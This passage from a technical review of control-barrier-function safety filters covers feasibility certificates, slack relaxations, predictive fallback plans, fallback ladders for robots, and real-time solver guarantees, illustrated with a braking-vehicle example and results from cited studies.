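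Engineers therefore distinguish feasibility at one instant from persistent feasibility, the property that a feasible action exists now and at every later step. The test above establishes only the first. To get the second, the barrier has to match what the brakes can do. With $h = d - v^2/6$, the same derivation gives

$$u \ge 3\left(1 - \frac{h}{v}\right)$$

As long as $h$ is zero or positive, the requirement never exceeds 3, so some command meets it. Applying that command keeps $h$ from going negative, so a suitable command also exists at the next moment, and so on until the vehicle stops. This argument treats time as continuous, but a real filter holds each command for 50 ms while the requirement keeps rising, so the design needs extra margin.

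Raising the gain can make an infeasible QP feasible again, but it doesn't shorten the vehicle's stopping distance. With 14 m left on the slippery road and the barrier still set for 4 m/s², raising the gain from 1 to 5 lowers the required braking from 3.4 to 1.0 m/s². The QP then has a solution for about a quarter of a second, but the vehicle still needs 16.7 m to stop.

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, explain when such tuning can work. They call infeasibility intrinsic if, at some point on the edge of the set, no available command can keep the state inside. No choice of barrier or gain will then help. They call it representational if such a command exists everywhere on the edge, but the chosen $h$ or gain makes the constraint stricter than safety requires. One of their examples is a system whose actuator can always hold the state between −1 and 1. With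 one gain, the constraint has a solution everywhere in that range. With half that gain, it has no solution in part of the interior, yet the state still stays in range. So the feasibility of the QP does not prove whether the machine is safe or in danger.

Their example of the intrinsic kind is similar to the braking vehicle. A point with limited acceleration must stay between two walls, and the barrier measures its distance from each wall but not its speed. In simulation they tried a fixed gain, a gain doubled when the program first became infeasible, and maximum braking from the start. The point crossed the wall in all three runs. They repaired the barrier by subtracting the stopping distance, which gives the same form as $d - v^2/(2a)$.

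Lin and colleagues also measure how far a set is from being sound, as the factor by which the actuators' range would have to grow. For the dry-road set on the slippery road, the factor is $4/3$, so the designer has to either make the brakes a third stronger or shrink the safe set to $d \ge v^2/6$.

### Certifying a whole region in advance

The braking vehicle has one command and one constraint, so a few lines of algebra show whether a safe command exists. With several constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all, even if each can be satisfied separately. Suppose the obstacle requires braking of at least 3.4 m/s², while a second barrier protects a car close behind by limiting braking to 2 m/s². Both limits are reasonable, but no command meets both, so the QP has no solution.

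For a single command, a solution exists when the largest lower limit does not exceed the smallest upper limit. In general, a set of linear constraints has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, cancels the command and leaves a contradiction. This is Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities. Here, adding $u \ge 3.4$ to $-u \ge -2$ gives $0 \ge 1.4$. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) applies the lemma to pairs of safety constraints on systems whose commands take effect after a delay.

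A check like this covers one state at a time, and a safety case needs all of them. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, provide a certificate for a whole region. It applies to machines with linear dynamics and to constraints with straight-line boundaries. Under some conditions on how the constraints and actuator limits line up, the states at which the QP has a solution are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, $Fx \le g$. The designer describes the region of interest in the same way, as $Ex \le f$. The QP then has a solution everywhere in the region if and only if there is a matrix $\Lambda$ with no negative entries such that

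$$\Lambda E = F \quad \text{and} \quad \Lambda f \le g$$

This holds because $Fx = \Lambda E x \le \Lambda f \le g$ for any $x$ in the region. Weighting the region's defining inequalities by a row of $\Lambda$ and adding them gives one feasibility condition. Solving a linear program either finds such a matrix or shows that none exists, without sampling states on a grid.

The braking vehicle can use this certificate if its barrier is a straight line. Take a headway rule, $h = d - \tau v$, and a top speed of 10 m/s. The barrier condition becomes $\tau u \ge v - \gamma(d - \tau v)$, and with brakes that deliver 4 m/s² it has a solution whenever

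$$v - \gamma(d - \tau v) \le 4\tau$$

In this region, $v \le 10$ and $-(d - \tau v) \le 0$. Adding the first inequality to $\gamma$ times the second gives $v - \gamma(d - \tau v) \le 10$, so the certificate exists if $4\tau \ge 10$, which means a headway of at least 2.5 seconds. With a headway of 1.8 seconds, it fails at the corner of the region where $d = 18$ m and $v = 10$ m/s, because the rule requires braking at 5.6 m/s² there. Changing the gain $\gamma$ doesn't help at that corner, because it multiplies $h$, which is zero. Mousavi and colleagues give a test that finds all such corners and, if there are none, calculates the smallest common gain that works.

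Mousavi and colleagues give an example with a position, a speed, five constraints and a command between −2 and 2. In their first design, the region where the filter was supposed to guarantee safety included a state that needed a command of at least 2.6, above the limit of 2. They removed that state from the region by lowering the gains in the first stage of two constraints from 1 to 0.5. They then showed that any common final gain of at least $7/19$, about 0.37, was enough for the remaining region, and chose 0.4. Under further conditions on the actuators and the weights in the QP, they prove persistent feasibility, meaning that from any start in the region, the state stays there and the filter always has a solution.

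The straight lines, however, keep the vehicle farther from the obstacle than it needs to be. At 10 m/s, a headway of 2.5 seconds keeps it 25 m away, although it can stop in 12.5 m. Using several line segments instead of one would reduce the excess distance but add constraints. The proof of persistent feasibility also requires the policy's command to be a function of the state and to change at a bounded rate as the state changes. A small network that takes distance and speed as inputs can meet that condition, but a camera-driven policy also responds to shadows and paint, which are not part of the state.

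The certificate also holds only for the linear model. Mousavi and colleagues designed a filter for an aircraft using a linear model at one speed and altitude, then tested it in a nonlinear simulation. All three constrained quantities stayed within their limits: roll rate peaked at 1.98 degrees per second against a limit of 2, sideslip at 0.248 degrees against 0.25, and sideways load at 0.0077 g against 0.008. They present this as an empirical check that the certificate does not cover. With peaks that close to the limits, a modest error in the model could have changed the result.

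### What makes a filter run out of commands

The causes of infeasibility differ a good deal, and so do their remedies. The examples below all concern the vehicle at 10 m/s.

| Cause | Situation | Braking required | Braking available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator saturation | Dry road, 18 m away, with a 1.8-second headway rule as the barrier | at least 5.6 m/s² | up to 4 m/s² |
| Conflicting constraints | Dry road, 14 m away, with a car close behind | at least 3.4 and at most 2 m/s² | up to 4 m/s² |
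| Rate limit | Dry road, 14 m away, brakes off until now and able to gain 0.5 m/s² per period | at least 3.4 m/s² | up to 0.5 m/s² |
| Model error | Slippery road, filter set for a dry one, vehicle starts 22.5 m away | passes 3 m/s² after 1.8 s | up to 3 m/s² |
| Start outside the recoverable set | Dry road, sensors first detect the obstacle at 10 m | at least 5 m/s² | up to 4 m/s² |

In the headway case, the vehicle is in no real danger because it can stop in 12.5 m. The rule requires harder braking than the vehicle can produce, and a better barrier fixes this. But when the obstacle first appears at 10 m, no barrier can help, and the vehicle needs longer-range sensing or a lower speed.

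Saturation can also result from a barrier that tightens over time. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) shrinks the permitted region on a schedule so that the system reaches a smaller safe set by a deadline. If the region shrinks too fast for the available control authority, no admissible command can keep the system inside it. Braking limits can also change during operation, as in the slippery-road example. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes barriers that adapt to time-varying limits and tests them on adaptive cruise control, but such a filter still needs a source of information about the new limit.

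Rate limits are easy to overlook because the actuator's maximum output can look sufficient. Autenrieb and colleagues account for them by adjusting the command limits at every step. The highest available command is the smaller of the actuator's maximum and the previous command plus the most it can increase in one period. In their simulated aircraft, the control surfaces can deflect by 0.5 radians either way but move only 0.02 radians per 10 ms period, so a full swing takes half a second. The filter found a solution at all 2,200 steps of the flight and kept the wing's angle to the airflow within its limit of 0.24 radians. Without the filter, the same controller reached 0.41 radians. This result covers only one manoeuvre, so it does not prove persistent feasibility, and Autenrieb and colleagues do not claim that it does.

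### Permitted commands that still lead out of the safe region

A filter that always finds a command guarantees only what $h$ describes, and only if the machine moves as the model predicts.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the first limit with a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. Their filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted further and further away because $h$ did not include the cart. In another example, a linear system with three state variables, the filter kept the protected variable positive while another grew without bound. Their analysis assumes actuators with no limits, and they expect real limits to make such drift harder to prevent.

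The second limit appears under disturbances. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to fly a simulated drone through mazes using laser range readings. A planner covers the route with overlapping cells, each an ellipsoid of permitted positions and speeds. Every 0.1 seconds, the barrier condition defines an ellipse of accelerations that keep the predicted next state inside the current cell.

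The safety layer replaces the exact QP-style calculation with a fixed number of simple steps. It starts from the centre $c$ of the ellipse, which is always permitted, and repeats

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\left[\,u - u_{\text{NN}} + 2m\,g(u)^{k-1} M (u - c)\right], \qquad g(u) = (u - c)^\top M (u - c)$$

$u_{\text{NN}}$ is the network's proposal, $M$ describes the shape of the ellipse, and $g(u) \le 1$ inside it. The first part of the bracket moves the command towards the proposal, and the second pushes it back towards the centre. Findeisen and colleagues prove that with a small enough step size $\eta$ and a large enough penalty weight $m$, no step leaves the ellipse, so the layer can stop after any number of steps and still return a permitted command. The exponent $k$ rises by one at each step, which brings the result closer to the nearest permitted command. For about 740 proposals outside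 the ellipse, the result was on average 1.4 m/s² from the nearest permitted command after one step and 0.1 m/s² after ten.

In calm air, the layer prevented wall collisions. With an untrained network, every unfiltered flight hit a wall and no filtered flight did, although none reached the goal either. Trained networks rarely crashed even without the layer. On 72 further mazes, a trained network hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, and adding the layer prevented all 18 crashes. But in an earlier set of 108 flights with the same small training set, adding the layer to a finished network cut the number of arrivals from 90 to 60, because some drones came to rest and ran out of time. A network trained with the layer in place reached the goal 102 times.

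Findeisen and colleagues then added a sideways gust. Some drones left their cell even though the layer sent only permitted accelerations, because the ellipse comes from a prediction without wind. A gust worth 1 m/s² changes the drone's speed by only 0.1 m/s in one step, but a drone at the edge of its cell has no room even for that. Once the drone is outside, the proof that the ellipse contains at least one permitted acceleration no longer applies. Findeisen and colleagues show flights in which the drone recovered and returned to its route, and they state that the clearance guarantee covers only the nominal motion.

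The standard remedy is to add a margin to the barrier condition, but margins use up control authority. Suppose an unmodelled slope may reduce the vehicle's braking deceleration by up to 0.5 m/s². To allow for it, the filter has to require an extra 0.5 m/s². At 13.5 m on the dry road, the requirement rises from 3.6 to 4.1 m/s², and the QP no longer has a solution. The same trade-off arises in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), where the controller learns unknown parameters as it operates. Its margins are largest at the start, when it has the least data, and the paper lists them among the reasons its QP may have no solution. The paper's safety theorem assumes that a solution exists. A safety case cannot assume that, so the design also has to specify what the controller does when the QP has no solution.

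## What should the controller do when no permitted command exists?

When a solver returns no command, the controller must first determine why. If the constraints have a solution that the solver failed to find, the controller should get a safe command some other way. If they have no solution, every command breaks at least one constraint, so the designer must decide in advance which violation is the least bad.

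### Feasible, infeasible or unresolved

Autenrieb and colleagues propose making the diagnosis with verified arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so a number that is really just below zero can come out as zero or just above. Verified arithmetic computes two bounds instead, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the exact value always lies between them. For the barrier condition $a^\top u \ge b$, with $M$ as the most that all the actuators together can contribute, there are three outcomes:

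- **Verified feasible.** The lower bound on $a^\top u - b$ is zero or more for the proposed command, and the command respects the actuator limits. The filter can send it.
- **Verified infeasible.** Even the upper bound on $M - b$ is below zero. No command meets the condition, and the emergency response has to start.
- **Unresolved.** The bounds are too wide to prove either.

For the braking vehicle at 10 m/s on a dry road, $M$ is 10. The value of $b$ is 8.5 at 14 m and 10.5 at 12 m, so it is clear in both cases which is larger. Very close to 12.5 m, $b$ and $M$ are almost equal, and rounding can hide which is larger.

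For an unresolved case, Autenrieb and colleagues suggest trying the command that sets every actuator to its most helpful limit. This command meets the condition if any command does, and otherwise should miss it by no more than about a rounding error, so it makes sense to brake fully for one period and check again. Treating unresolved cases as infeasible might trigger an emergency because of a rounding error, while treating them as feasible would put an unproven claim into the safety case.

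Autenrieb and colleagues' benchmark shows why a solver's error message is a poor guide to whether a problem is infeasible. The interior-point solver failed on seven feasible problems, and in five of those failures it could not compute a search direction. A controller that treated every such failure as infeasibility would have started an emergency response seven times when a safe command was available. A second general-purpose solver, which used an active-set method, solved every feasible problem. Autenrieb and colleagues' own direct method also recognised every infeasible problem, even though $b$ exceeded $M$ by only about one part in a hundred million.

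However, the benchmark used ordinary arithmetic, and the worst command that the direct method returned for a feasible problem missed the condition by $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$. That error is too small to matter physically, but a verifier could not certify such a command, so the benchmark does not show how often the unresolved outcome would occur in practice.

### Relaxing the constraint at a price

The most common response to infeasibility is to build some give into the program. A slack variable $s$ measures how far the command falls short of the safety constraint, and the objective charges for it. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral dissertation, uses this form:

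$$\min_{u,\ s \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \rho s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u \ge b - s, \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

The actuator limits remain hard constraints because relaxing them would not give the tyres more grip. The program always has a solution because a large enough $s$ satisfies the safety constraint for any command.

That convenience makes the result harder to interpret. In one example, the vehicle is at 14 m and moving at 10 m/s, and the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s². The barrier requires 3.4 m/s². The brakes can deliver 4 m/s² on the dry road and 3 m/s² on the slippery one, and the program is given the correct limit.

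| Penalty weight $\rho$ | Dry road: braking | Dry road: slack | Slippery road: braking | Slippery road: slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.33 m/s² | 2.67 | 2.33 m/s² | 2.67 |
| 1 | 3.22 m/s² | 0.44 | 3 m/s² | 1 |
| 100 | 3.398 m/s² | 0.005 | 3 m/s² | 1 |

With the lowest weight, the command and the slack are the same on both roads, although a permitted command exists on only one. A positive slack alone therefore doesn't prove infeasibility. The slack may be positive because a small violation adds less to the total penalty than moving further from the policy's command. With a quadratic penalty, this happens at any finite weight whenever the safety constraint forces a correction. Derajić makes the same point and adds that the safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero.

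The low weight also wastes braking. On the slippery road the tyres could deliver 3 m/s², but the filter asks for only 2.33.

A linear penalty, $\rho s$, would make the slack exactly zero on the dry road once $\rho$ reached 0.96. But that threshold changes with the state and the policy's proposal, so the designer would need a weight high enough for all of them.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) avoids the problem by solving two programs in sequence. The first finds the smallest possible constraint violation. The second finds the command closest to the policy's proposal without exceeding that violation. At 14 m on the dry road, the first program returns zero slack and the second returns 3.4 m/s². On the slippery road, the first returns a slack of 1, which only full braking achieves. With this method, a positive slack does mean that no command meets the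 original constraint, apart from rounding. The method requires a second optimisation per period, but the first program depends only on the current state, so it can run while the policy computes its proposal.

### Deciding which constraint yields

When several safety constraints conflict, the designer also has to decide how to divide the violation among them. Suppose again that the obstacle requires braking of at least 3.4 m/s², while a car close behind limits it to 2 m/s². If both constraints have a slack with the same heavy penalty, the filter commands about 2.7 m/s² and violates each limit by 0.7 m/s². If the vehicle braked constantly at that rate from 14 m away, it would hit the obstacle at 4.9 m/s, and the car behind might hit the vehicle as well.

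The alternative is to rank the constraints. The filter first minimises the violation of the most important constraint, then holds that value fixed while it minimises the violation of the next, and so on. It minimises the distance from the policy's command last. With the obstacle ranked first, the vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s² and only the constraint for the car behind is violated, by 1.4. Wabersich and Zeilinger's procedure also puts safety before closeness to the policy's command, but it adds all the safety violations together, so it does not rank one hazard above another.

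The safety case needs to support any ranking of constraints, because the ranking is a claim about which violations have worse consequences. Hitting a wall is usually worse than being hit from behind at low speed, but avoiding a plastic bag on the road should not take priority over avoiding a collision with a lorry following closely. Reviewers can dispute an explicit order much more easily than one that depends on numerical weights in a solver file.

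With only one safety constraint, a simpler option is for the filter to apply the command that comes closest to satisfying it, as Autenrieb and colleagues suggest for unresolved cases. For the braking vehicle, this is full braking. From 14 m on the slippery road, the vehicle then hits the obstacle at 4 m/s, compared with 5.9 m/s if it held the 2.33 m/s² from the low-weight slack program.

This command needs no solver or tuning, so it is attractive as a last resort inside the filter. But it optimizes only one number at one instant. In Autenrieb and colleagues' simulated aircraft, it would move all four control surfaces as far as their limits allowed to push the nose down. The constraint covers only the wing's angle to the airflow, not the load on the structure.

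### Keeping a verified plan in reserve

The responses so far choose a command for the present moment. A predictive safety filter prepares for trouble earlier, by letting the policy act only while a complete escape plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe such a filter for reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, with a perfectly known model $f$, the filter solves this problem at every step:

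$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{nom}} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_N \in S_f$$

The plan starts at the current state $x_0$ and covers $N$ steps. $X$ contains the states that break no limit, and $U$ contains the commands the actuators can carry out. The last predicted state must lie in the terminal safe set $S_f$, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the braking vehicle, $S_f$ can be the set of states in which it is stopped in front of the obstacle with the brakes on. Only the first command has to resemble the policy's proposal, and the remaining commands are there for safety.

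Suppose the vehicle is 13.2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the policy commands coasting. The filter finds a plan that coasts for one 50 ms period and then brakes fully for 50 periods. This plan would stop the vehicle 0.2 m short of the obstacle, so the filter allows the coasting. One period later the vehicle is 12.7 m away, and the policy commands coasting again. Coasting would leave 12.2 m, but the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop, so no plan that starts with coasting can stop it in time. The filter raises the braking command to about 2.4 m/s², the gentlest braking for this period that still allows the vehicle to stop in time if it brakes fully from the next period on.

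The filter can be sure of finding something at 12.7 m because it already has the rest of the previous plan. In general, if the plan at one step was $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$, then a valid plan at the next step is

$$u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}, u_f$$

where $u_f$ is a command that keeps the machine inside $S_f$. This is the shifted solution. Since it exists at every step, the problem stays feasible for as long as the assumptions hold. Control papers call this recursive feasibility, another name for persistent feasibility.

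The stored plan is just as useful when the solver fails. If the solver crashed at 12.7 m, the controller could carry out the plan's next command, full braking, and the vehicle would stop 0.2 m short. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 algorithm handles infeasibility slightly differently. Its terminal controller must keep the machine within the machine's limits but not necessarily inside $S_f$, so the shifted plan may fail at its last step. When the full problem has no solution, the filter solves it again with a shorter horizon, which shrinks by one step each time. The rest of the old plan guarantees that this shorter problem has a solution. Once the horizon runs out, the terminal controller takes over.

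*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses a counter for the same purpose. It records how long ago the filter last found a plan. The proof covers any number of infeasible steps in a row.

### When the stored plan fails

The guarantee holds only if the machine starts from a state that has a plan and the terminal set is safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, points out that a small, simple terminal set is enough, because planning over many steps enlarges the region from which the filter can certify safety. Planning over more steps requires more computation during operation. With standstill as the terminal set, the vehicle needs a horizon of at least 50 steps to stop from 10 m/s.

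The model must also be right. If the stored plan assumes braking at 4 m/s² but the road allows only 3 m/s², a vehicle that starts full braking 12.7 m from the obstacle hits it at 4.9 m/s. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) allows for disturbances by storing a feedback rule instead of a fixed list of commands, so each command depends on how far the machine has drifted from the plan. For any disturbance within a known bound, the rule keeps the machine within its limits for $N$ steps and returns it to the safe set, where the same rule can start again. To cover the braking example, the bound would have to include a 25% loss of braking, which would make the safe set smaller.

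Finally, the constraints must not change unexpectedly. Derajić explains that the shifting argument fails when a robot discovers its surroundings as it moves, because a new observation can change the terminal set between steps. The old plan may then end in a place that now contains an obstacle. Even if each terminal set is safe for the map it came from, the guarantee can still fail unless successive sets are compatible.

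The stored plan is therefore a good fallback when the solver fails, but a poor one when the model is wrong. A slippery road that makes the barrier program infeasible also invalidates a plan made for dry tarmac, so the program and the plan are exposed to a common-cause failure.

If the machine has already left the region where plans exist, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 method may bring it back. They note that adding slack to the planning problem guarantees a solution, but not that the machine returns to safety. Their method tightens the constraints step by step along the plan and applies a control barrier function, with its own penalty, to the final state. They prove that the smallest total violation falls from one step to the next until it reaches zero. They tested the method in simulation on a two-dimensional linear system and a nonlinear vehicle.

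This kind of recovery suits limits that a machine can exceed without an accident, such as the temperature limit of a cooling plant. It comes too late when the limit is a wall, because the first violation is a collision.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Robots with many joints and tasks often need more than one emergency behaviour. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose a ladder of four in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. All three work for the company Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology and say their design overlaps with an industrial product concept, so their evaluation is not independent.

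In their system, a policy and other planners propose up to 16 short sequences of actions. A learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk, and a shield with no learned parts rejects any that fail one of eight checks, such as collision with the mapped surroundings, joint limits or stability. If the shield rejects everything, the robot goes through the ladder:

1. **Stop**, using a braking manoeuvre verified in advance.
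2. **Recover**, by reversing to the most recent state in which the shield accepted at least one proposal.
3. **Replan**, with more and more varied proposals over a shorter horizon.
4. **Escalate**, by asking a human to take remote control and logging the observations.

An empty list here differs from an infeasible QP because the shield has only rejected 16 samples, not proved that no safe action exists. If each sample independently had a 20% chance of passing, all 16 would fail about 3% of the time. In Autenrieb and colleagues' terms, this is closer to an unresolved case than to a verified infeasible one.

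That is the reason to replan, since doubling the number of proposals would cut the 3% to 0.08%. New proposals still have to pass the shield, but a wider search is more likely to find an action that the shield wrongly accepts. Wan and colleagues identified the same problem with repeated tries at a gate.

Stopping is the best-supported response when no permitted command exists. Zhong and colleagues describe the braking manoeuvre as verified for every state in the operating envelope and therefore always available. This is plausible because one of the shield's eight checks accepts a sequence only if the robot could still brake safely at the end of the part it executes. If the robot starts in a state from which it can stop, and every accepted action preserves that ability, stopping remains available. Limiting the envelope only by top speed would not be enough for the braking vehicle, because no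 manoeuvre works at 10 m/s and 10 m from an obstacle. The survey describes the same idea as model predictive shielding, in which the filter simulates one fixed backup policy instead of optimising a plan.

"Always" still depends on the stated assumption that the robot's model is conservative and its map of free space is as reliable as the sensor's specification. Zhong and colleagues exclude unmodelled payloads, sensor blind spots and obstacles that change shape, and also mention a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. Stopping must also be safe, which it is not for a fixed-wing aircraft or a two-legged robot mid-step.

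The robot is supposed to try the rungs of the ladder in order until one succeeds. Stopping is the first rung, so if stopping always succeeds, the robot never reaches the other three. A more sensible reading is that the robot stops first and then uses the later rungs to get moving again.

On that reading, the later fallback steps still need evidence, but it can be weaker because the robot has already stopped. Reversing relies on the path behind the robot still being clear. A person may have walked into that path, and Zhong and colleagues describe no separate check on it. Escalation relies on a working link, an available operator, and a robot that can wait safely for a response.

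### Why each rung needs its own count

Zhong and colleagues rightly want designers to report how often a robot reaches each rung, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. Their own results give only one overall fallback rate. They ran 600 episodes per configuration on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Configuration | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Fallback rate |
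|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| Policy with shield | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| Random choice, with shield | 31% | 7% | 12% |
| Learned ranking, with shield | 62% | 3% | 8% |

The shield clearly helps, but the collision rate still varies between 3% and 7% depending on how the robot chooses among permitted actions. If the shield had removed every action that leads to a collision, that choice would not affect the collision rate. Either some permitted actions were unsafe, or some collisions happened during fallbacks. Reporting how often the robot used each rung, and how many collisions followed, would help distinguish these explanations.

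A safety case also needs the counts for each rung, because rungs fail at different rates. Suppose 8% of episodes need a fallback, and stopping fails once in 100,000 attempts. Stopping then contributes $8 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per episode. If one in eight of those fallbacks goes on to a human operator, who makes a dangerous mistake once in a hundred times, escalation adds $10^{-4}$ failures per episode, 125 times as much. The overall fallback rate would still be 8% if no episode reached the operator.

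### Assuming that a fallback exists

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) leaves the question open. Its shield sets a cost limit for each step by dividing the remaining total cost budget by the number of remaining steps, then tightens that limit in dense or changing traffic. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the shield replaces it with a fallback action.

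The central theorem is that every executed action respects the limit. Its proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that a fallback within the limit exists at every state the vehicle encounters, so the controller can use the fallback whenever the policy's action fails the check. The difficult part of the safety claim is showing that this assumption holds.

In the experiments, the fallback is the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk, which may still exceed the limit. The method can also make its own constraint impossible to satisfy. If the budget is 1 and another driver causes an unavoidable cost of 1.2, the remaining budget is −0.2. The limit is then negative, and since costs are never negative, no action can satisfy it for the rest of the episode.

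In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the theory assumes a feasible fallback and that machines with continuous commands may need a better way to find one. The results do not include the number of steps on which no action met the limit, so readers cannot tell how often the assumption failed.

A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) tree would include the assumption that a fallback exists in every state the vehicle might reach. The stopping check in Zhong and colleagues' shield turns much of that assumption into a goal, a claim that a braking model and test records can support.

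## How can the filter be guaranteed to answer in time?

A filter needs time to compute, and the vehicle keeps moving while it does. Put the vehicle 12.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, where full braking can only just stop it. If the new command arrives 100 ms late and the brakes keep following the old one, which was to coast, the vehicle covers another metre before it starts to brake. It then hits the obstacle at

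$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 11.5} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8 \text{ m/s}$$

From this starting point, the impact speed grows with the square root of the delay. Cutting the delay to 25 ms therefore only halves the impact speed, to 1.4 m/s.

### Why average speed is poor evidence

A filter that must answer within each 50 ms period might take 5 ms in all but one period in 10,000, and 120 ms in that one. Its average time would be 5.01 ms, about a tenth of the period, but it would still answer late about seven times an hour, because an hour has 72,000 periods.

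Late answers also tend to come at bad moments. The solver has little to do when the policy's command already meets every constraint. It needs more computation when several constraints restrict the command at once, which often happens when the machine is close to a limit. In *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026) chose a route of three straight steps because it required more computation than a figure-eight flight, which looked more demanding but activated no constraints. An average solve time over uneventful driving therefore mostly reflects easy problems.

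Four different claims about a filter's algorithm are easy to confuse:

1. It terminates, meaning that it eventually stops with an answer or a report of failure.
2. Its number of iterations has a known upper limit.
3. Its number of arithmetic operations has a known upper limit. This requires a limit on the work in each iteration as well.
4. Its execution time on a particular processor has a known upper limit, the worst-case execution time.

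A deadline argument needs the worst-case execution time because it is the only one of the four measured in milliseconds. The other three are steps towards it, and many papers on "certified" solvers stop at one of them.

### One constraint: the breakpoint sweep

A filter with a single safety constraint can do without a general-purpose solver. Autenrieb and colleagues reduce the search to one number, $\lambda \ge 0$, which sets how far the filter pushes the command towards safety. For a given $\lambda$, the command to actuator $i$ is

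$$u_i(\lambda) = \min\left\{u_{i,\max},\ \max\left\{u_{i,\min},\ u_{\text{nom},i} + \frac{a_i}{w_i}\lambda\right\}\right\}$$

so a value outside the actuator's limits becomes the nearest limit. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, each actuator moves towards the limit at which it helps most, so $a^\top u$ never falls. The filter looks for the smallest $\lambda$ at which $a^\top u$ reaches the required value $b$.

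Suppose the vehicle has separate front and rear brakes that can supply up to 2.5 and 1.5 m/s² of deceleration. The policy commands 0.5 m/s² from each, but the barrier requires 3.4 m/s² in total. With equal weights, both commands rise together until the rear brake reaches its limit, when the total is 3.0 m/s². The front brake then supplies the remaining 0.4 m/s² and ends at 1.9 m/s². The total rises linearly between breakpoints, such as the one where the rear brake reaches its limit, so the filter can find the exact answer with a single division.

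Each actuator can cause at most two breakpoints, one when it leaves the unhelpful limit and one when it reaches the helpful limit. The sweep therefore processes at most $2n$ breakpoints for $n$ actuators, or $n$ if the policy's command was within the limits. On random problems with 32 actuators, Autenrieb and colleagues saw at most 39 of the 64 possible breakpoints. The median running time was 0.054 ms, compared with 0.524 ms and 0.514 ms for two general-purpose methods.

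The limit of $2n$ matters more to a safety case than the tenfold gain in speed. The times are medians measured in MATLAB, and Autenrieb and colleagues state that they do not guarantee a worst-case execution time on hardware. They also note that the program has to sort the breakpoints first. A fixed sorting procedure and a list padded to constant length would make every run perform the same number of comparisons and sums, but engineers would still have to analyse the compiled program on its processor. The sweep also doesn't work for two safety constraints, so it could not handle an obstacle ahead and a car close behind at the same time.

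### Several constraints: solving the problem in advance

When the filter has several constraints, the designer can work out the solutions before the machine runs. Each combination of active constraints, meaning those that hold with equality at the solution, has its own region of states and a formula that gives the command there. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive these formulas in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* for any number of constraints, provided that a solution exists and the active constraints are independent of each other.

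For the braking vehicle at 10 m/s, with the policy asking for 1 m/s², the filter passes the command on unchanged beyond 20 m. Between 12.5 m and 20 m, the command is $4(1 - h/v)$.

The number of combinations to consider doubles with each added constraint, so twenty constraints give more than a million. Most of them can be ruled out if the machine has few actuators, because the number of independent constraints cannot exceed the number of commands. Even so, the approach works best for small problems.

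The filtering problem for an electric motor is small enough to solve in advance. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at Bosch that limits two motor currents and has to answer every 150 µs. The precomputed solution has 127 regions, and at run time the program finds the right region and evaluates a linear formula. This took between 14.5 and 23.7 µs on average, depending on the tuning, and the calculated worst case over all regions was 28.04 µs. In a larger simulated example, a chain of five pendulums, the filter instead solved the optimisation problem at every step, which took 3.4 ms on average. The paper gives no upper limit for that time.

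Mestres and colleagues propose a compromise for larger problems. The filter stores the current region, checks a few inequalities to see whether the state is still there, and calls a solver only when the state has moved to another region. This greatly reduces computation, for instance when a policy trains in many simulations at once. The deadline argument must still cover the solver, however, because the slowest step includes a solver call. That call happens when a different set of constraints becomes active, possibly because the machine is approaching a limit.

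### Interior-point methods with a known iteration count

An interior-point method starts well inside the constraints and reduces a measure of the remaining error as it approaches the solution. The number of iterations usually depends on how far the starting point is from the solution, which nobody knows in advance.

Wu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, avoid this difficulty for problems whose only constraints are an upper and a lower limit on each variable. The midpoint of the limits is then always a valid start, and after scaling, the average error there is exactly 1. They prove that each iteration multiplies the average error by at most $(1 - 0.2348/\sqrt{2n})^2$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The method stops when the total error, $2n$ times the average, is no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. It therefore needs at most

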